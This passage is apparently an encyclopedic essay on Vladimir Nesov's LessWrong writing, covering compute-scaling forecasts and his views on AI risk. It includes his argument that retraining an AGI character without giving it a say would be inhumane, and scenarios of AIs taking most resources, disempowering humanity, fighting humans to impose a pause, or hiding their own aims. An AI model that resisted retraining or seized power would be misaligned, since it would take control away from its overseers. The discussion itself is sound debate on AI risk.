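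Greenblatt also pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins could fall, making computing cheaper. Nesov answered that even if 60% of a system's cost were avoidable margin, removing it would take only 2.8 years off the 22. If the price cut came early, it would also add to growth before 2029 and make the later slowdown look sharper. He later put the margin at about 25% of a data centre's cost, which by the same arithmetic would take off less than a year.

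Benjamin Todd worried that Nesov was too optimistic, because better chips depend on research budgets, and if spending on chips stops growing, chips might nearly stop improving too. Nesov said that he took the 1.4 from a long trend as an anchor and wasn't confident in it, and he agreed that the slowdown would be worse if the trend broke.

Another commenter estimated growth from the supply side. If chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and chips become 1.2 times as efficient, available compute grows about 1.56-fold a year, not 1.4-fold. Nesov revised his estimate most of the way towards this figure. He noted that the largest technology companies now spend three to four times as much a year, after inflation, as the largest projects of the dot-com bubble cost around 2000. Similar growth after 2028 would bring the second 2,000-fold rise forward from 2050 to 2045. He still predicted "wailing and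 gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s" before spending recovered.

The research group Epoch AI makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on investors losing patience. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that sites above 1 GW typically take several years to build, and that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two.

How much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 each year. It combines its model with OpenAI's spending forecasts to produce a mainly illustrative scenario in which AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

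Nesov thinks such rates exaggerate the progress that builds up over many years, because many improvements help only the models of their day. Similarly, a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after does not end up with a thousand times as much fruit. He cited a direct comparison in which six years of changes to the standard model design cut the computing needed by a factor of five, or about 1.3 a year. A commenter replied that most well-known improvements still help at larger scales, and cited other measurements of about 4 a year. Nesov's comparison left out MoE designs and most gains from later training, so 1.3 probably underestimates overall progress.

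### The revision of 2026

By mid-2026, in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, Nesov had switched to assuming that a training run lasts three months, uses FP8, and that a company devotes only part of its chips to pretraining. He estimated 1.3e27 FLOPs for the largest models of 2026, 2e28 for 2028 and 2.2e29 for 2031. The figures for 2026 and 2028 are lower than his earlier ones partly because he now dates a model about a year after the hardware it trains on.

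Growth still slows in this version, but much less. Pretraining compute rises about 3.9 times a year from 2026 to 2028 and 2.2 times a year from 2028 to 2031, well above the 1.4 times a year in the original forecast. The main reason is that Nesov now expected much higher spending. He expected a leading company to have 10 GW of its own computing by the end of 2027 and 40 GW by the end of 2030. At his October 2025 prices, 40 GW costs $360–440bn a year, far more than the $200bn every two years he had once considered a plausible steady state.

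He had also argued that developers could partly work around limited data. He assumed that 200 trillion tokens of unique data would be available, including material other than text, while a 2028 model would ideally use 900 trillion. A developer could make up the 4.5-fold shortfall by training a model 2.1 times larger and going over the data 2.1 times. One commenter objected that the ideal number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, which would make the shortage worse. Nesov expected the number to stay roughly stable, but admitted that this was only his prior assumption.

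The same estimates suggest why progress seemed to stall in 2024. To produce each token, the machines serving a model must read its parameters from memory, so a model spread over too many machines becomes slow. Nesov calculated that a model trained with the computing available in 2024 should have about 4.2 trillion parameters in total, while the servers of the time could run only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion at a reasonable speed. Two racks of the newer Blackwell chips could handle about 27 trillion. In spring 2025 Nesov had said that later chips could not repeat this fix.

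### How the forecast has fared so far

Nesov's early hardware estimates have broadly matched the largest projects since then. Around the start of 2025, he expected training systems of 1 GW in 2026–2027. According to Epoch AI, the developer Crusoe planned to expand its Abilene campus, which serves OpenAI, to 1.2 GW by 2026. In his mid-2026 post, Nesov put the site at 800,000 compute dies, or 400,000 two-die Blackwell chips, which is the low end of the range he gave in spring 2025.

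He has raised his forecasts for the next few years. In the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, he said the trend implied 5 GW systems in 2028, but he thought 2 GW more likely because he saw too little talk of building anything larger. By mid-2026 he expected a 2028 model to use 3 GW for pretraining alone, and a 2029 model to use 5 GW. These forecasts depend on companies finding the money.

The case for doubting RLVR now looks somewhat weaker. In spring 2025 Nesov wrote that if R1-style training failed to scale or generalise, nothing substantially new would happen by 2027. At the time, he thought OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 very likely had different base models, so it was hard to tell how much the extra training had added. In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* he guessed instead that the pretrained model behind GPT-4o was also the base for o3 and later GPT-5.1. If that is right, OpenAI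 improved its models several times using the same base model.

Even so, RLVR may only have made that model's rare successes reliable. To settle the question, someone would have to train one base model with far more RLVR than Yue and colleagues used, then compare the trained model with the base model over many attempts.

Nesov's central forecast, about the years after 2028, remains untested. He predicts that if spending levels off, growth in computing will fall to between 1.4 and 1.6 times a year. The forecast does not apply if AI revenue keeps paying for ever larger systems.

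## His views on AI risk and human disempowerment

Nesov's writing on AI risk is mostly about what would happen to people after AI overtakes them. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post from the summer of 2025, he argued that advanced AIs would probably take almost all the resources within humanity's reach, and that people would then survive only if the AIs cared about them at least slightly.

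Nesov uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) for AI that can keep developing new technology without essential human input, up to and including superintelligence. He argues that the first AGIs would transform the world even if they were no more intelligent than the best human minds, because an AI can think faster than a brain, merge what many copies have learned into one mind, and make further copies for almost nothing.

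### Surviving without control

Nesov argues that if frontier AI development stays on its present course and soon produces AGI, a likely outcome is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives and may live very well but never gets more than a sliver of the available resources. He measures the loss against the roughly 4 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach.

Nesov compares how a superintelligence might treat humans with how people treat animals. Wild species die out when preserving them is difficult or takes a lot of resources. Farmed animals suffer as a side effect of people extracting something useful from them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no such reason to keep them in bad conditions. Keeping them in good conditions would take only some matter and computing power, since it would already have the technology.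 Even a slight preference for human survival could then be enough. Similarly, he suggests, people probably wouldn't want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. If the AIs also keep their own values from drifting, the arrangement lasts indefinitely.

In Nesov's view, disempowered people would lose the chance to grow. The matter around one star can support only so much computation, so nobody living there could ever match the strongest AIs. A small share of resources would also limit how long people and their civilisation could last in the very distant future, as resources run out everywhere. Nesov doesn't count being governed by a superintelligence as part of the loss, because he expects it in every future where humanity survives, including the best ones. He notes that people obey the laws of physics in every detail without having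 their will coerced.

When a commenter asked whether he expected this outcome by default, Nesov gave rough odds of "maybe" 2% for humanity capturing a significant part of the reachable universe, 20% for extinction, and perhaps 1% for futures warped against what people would want on reflection, even within their limited resources. He didn't put a number on permanent disempowerment, but these odds leave about 77% for it. He showed no calculation for his estimates.

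His 20% estimate is about "the future of humanity", not the chance that AI kills everyone now alive. He uses the phrase to mean everything that grows out of present civilisation, which may eventually include no biological humans. One commenter worried that a superintelligence would turn the living world into computing hardware before it protected anyone. Nesov answered that a stingy superintelligence could restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be humans as the first society. He wrote that this "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity", so it would count as survival.

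Another reader called the scenario a fragile balance, because AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. The balance is less fragile than it sounds, because even 1% of the reachable universe would be 40 million galaxies, which leaves a huge range between sparing humanity one star and giving it a significant share. The scenario is weakest at the lower end of that range, where the AIs may not care enough to spare anything.

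A commenter challenged this point with an analogy from Yudkowsky, in which the Earth's sunlight is about as small a share of a superintelligence's wealth as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's, yet billionaires don't hand strangers a couple of dollars. Nesov replied that there are too many people for billionaires to pay everyone who might ask, whereas humanity as a whole is a single conspicuous case that would take few resources to preserve. The commenter thought that humanity might look to a superintelligence just as one stranger looks to a billionaire, and cited indigenous peoples and extinct species. Nesov conceded that his argument fails without some minimal goodwill and that needing few resources "only helps up to a point".

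In a later exchange he described the relation as one of hosts and tenants. Every intelligent being that originated on Earth would either belong to the governing superintelligences or live on computing power that one of them controls. The host would watch for anything dangerous and otherwise leave its tenants fairly free. His correspondent doubted that several superintelligences could trust one another, because each could copy itself instead of relying on partners and any of them might be scheming. Nesov thought they could learn to predict one another well enough to cooperate and could set up incentives, as people and nations do.

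Twelve LessWrong comments between September 2025 and February 2026 link to the post. Several appeared in discussions of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Nesov agrees with them that humanity is on course to lose control but thinks it will probably survive.

### Language models as imitations of people

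Nesov expects any goodwill AIs have toward people to come from human writing. In early 2023, in a LessWrong discussion of how close AGI was, he wrote that the characters a language model plays are imitations of humans, so there was "some chance they remain human-like on reflection", meaning after they had learned for a long time from material they generated themselves. Failing that, they might stay human enough to think that people matter morally. This depended on developers not using reinforcement learning to push the models too far from their origins, and not having them play grossly inhuman characters. He admitted that this was "not much of a theory of alignment", but thought nothing better would be available in the next few years.

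Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, so the hope looks weaker than it did in 2023. In the 2025 post, Nesov still saw support for it in the models' human training data and in the training that makes chatbots behave as people prefer.

Nesov did not think that human-like AGIs would solve the alignment problem merely by being decent. An AGI with good values can still build a successor without them, and competition would press it to do so just as it presses humans. But an AGI would be faster, and might do years of work on the problem in a period too short for people to achieve anything. He called this a possible second chance, and thought there would probably be no third. Elsewhere in the discussion he wrote that language models are progress towards alignment in the way that dodging a brick is progress towards making good soup, since the cook has to stay alive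 but still has to make the soup.

Nesov already expressed the disempowerment thesis in these exchanges. He wrote that such AGIs might take most of the reachable universe for themselves and still let humanity live, since letting it live would be safe and take a trivial amount of resources.

Some readers doubted that models resemble humans deeply enough. One pointed out that models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves as no human writer would, which suggests that their imitation of humans fails in unfamiliar situations. Nesov answered that models affect the world through their behaviour, so strange internal workings do no harm if the behaviour is fine, and that models might correct odd behaviour by writing new training data for themselves. Another reader thought that a model could settle into any of a vast number of characters as it reflected, and that a character that was almost right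 could still be fatal. Nesov expected an already human-like character to stay human-like, because preserving that quality would be part of the purpose of reflecting.

A third objection was that a model might contain a hidden process with aims of its own that nobody would notice until it was too late. Nesov agreed that this was an issue and said he had explicitly assumed that the AGIs would handle their own alignment problem properly. His argument therefore assumes that the hardest part of the problem gets solved.

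He also held that AGI-level characters would be people, and that the most immediate task in alignment was to prevent their inhumane treatment. He thought it would be inhumane, for example, to retrain a character's model or decide what happens to its copies without giving the character a competent say, once that became possible. When a sceptic objected that Conan Doyle was a person and Sherlock Holmes only a character, Nesov replied, "Not yet!" He thought an AGI that competently carried out Holmes's will would bring Holmes into existence as an actual person.

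### The case for a lasting pause

In early 2023 Nesov was unsure that regulating computing power would help. He thought language models, which were in the lead, might be alignable, but he considered the rival approaches nearly hopeless to align. In his view, extra time would help safety theorists, but it would also help developers of the rival approaches. By the summer of 2025 he was arguing for a lasting Pause on creating any AGI. His emphasis had changed, though the two positions are compatible because a ban on all AGI would also stop the rival approaches.

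His argument depends on the timescale. Humanity has no known intelligent rivals for the reachable universe, and any aliens are astronomically far away, but an AGI would be a competitor on the same planet. He argued that even if AGIs gave humanity a small share of the universe within ten years, humanity could have obtained far more by waiting, even for 1,000 years. In the comments he estimated that the expansion of the universe puts one more galaxy out of reach every few years. A thousand-year delay would therefore lose a few hundred galaxies out of 4 billion, or less than a ten-millionth of the total.

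Some opponents of a pause fear that humanity would destroy itself in another way while it waited. Nesov replied that almost all the other existential risks on this timescale are man-made, and that a world able to maintain a pause could probably prevent those as well. This is persuasive for dangers that need similar controls. But a successful pause would be weaker evidence that the world could prevent engineered pathogens, because training frontier AI takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, while a small laboratory might be enough to make a dangerous pathogen.

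Nesov thought the main argument left for developing AGI quickly was that it might cure ageing in time for people now alive. He was scathing about putting this ahead of the whole human future, and asked why so few people who claim to care about living longer sign up for cryonics, which he had defended on Overcoming Bias years earlier. A commenter said he hadn't signed up because a restored copy might not have his own first-person experience, and because the storage might fail during a period of upheaval. Nesov replied that the storage vessels lose only about 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day and need topping up every few days or weeks. He also thought that a superintelligence could infer a mind from the positions of the molecules in a damaged brain. The commenter was ready to reconsider, but still saw no reason to expect that the restored person would be him. So people can sincerely want to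 live longer and still decline cryonics because they doubt it works.

The post describes how AGIs might impose the Pause themselves, though it doesn't propose a treaty, a limit on computing power or anyone to enforce it. As AGIs became saner than humans, they might refuse to risk building a superintelligence that nobody knew how to align, since it would endanger them too. Meanwhile, society would keep handing over control until some faction of AGIs was strong enough to stop further development, perhaps for decades. Nesov didn't present this as a rescue, because the AGIs would not yet have an overwhelming advantage over humanity and the two sides might fight. He expected the fight to favour the AGIs.

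One reader thought an AGI-imposed pause was unlikely and expected any real AGI to want faster progress. He thought AIs might lack humans' attachment to their current values, and so might welcome smarter successors with different values.

An earlier argument of Nesov's also counts against it. After OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in late 2024, he wrote that AI would probably start improving itself before it reached AGI, which made the AGI threshold less relevant to the timing than he had expected. Just as evolution built human minds without understanding them, a merely competent engineer might reach superintelligence by scaling and refining existing designs. Others replied that such improvement might soon hit a limit, or that AI research is among the hardest work humans do. If Nesov was right, however, AIs could produce a superintelligence before any AGI was wise enough to object. The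 2025 post allows for this, listing a reckless company getting there first as one of the alternatives.

### Research for machines to finish

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, published on 9 April 2025, Nesov argued that even if powerful AI is only a few years away, it is reasonable to keep prioritising safety research that humans alone would need decades to make useful. He assumed that AI systems will at some point do much of the alignment research themselves, and that people will be better able to direct them towards lines of work that humans already partly understand. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory could then serve as a prompt, and without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. His main examples were agent foundations (the theory of what it is to be an agent) and decision theory, the field of his own work on UDT. He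 contrasted them with studying the insides of language models or keeping untrusted AI under control, which could more plausibly be useful soon.

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, thought short timelines reduce the value of such research, probably by a factor of ten. Deep theory takes time from safety work on existing systems or from policy, and a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas in the AIs that inherit it. He also suspected motivated reasoning, because people who have invested in long-term theory would look for a reason to continue. The factor of ten is a guess, but the point about lost time is strong. Nesov showed that unfinished theory keeps some value, which is a weaker claim than his title makes, and he did not compare that value with the value of the alternatives.

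Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI researchers will pursue a theory only if somebody assigns it to them, and that probably nobody will if the leaders of AI companies don't respect it. He therefore wanted theorists to work on their credibility now. John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, disagreed, saying that outsiders can already use nearly the best models for whatever they like. Others answered that companies might keep their strongest models to themselves or use most of their computing power for their own projects.

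The most basic objection was that the plan needs trustworthy AI before anyone has solved the problem of making AI trustworthy. Kabir Kumar thought the plan wrongly assumed that AIs capable of this research would have little will of their own. The commenter Haiku dismissed the post as a comfort to people who wanted to carry on as before, and argued that governance could prevent disaster without a technical solution. Nesov did not reply to any of them in the thread. A few months later he argued for a Pause, which was closer to Haiku's position, though a Pause would also give human theorists the decades he had assumed they wouldn't get.
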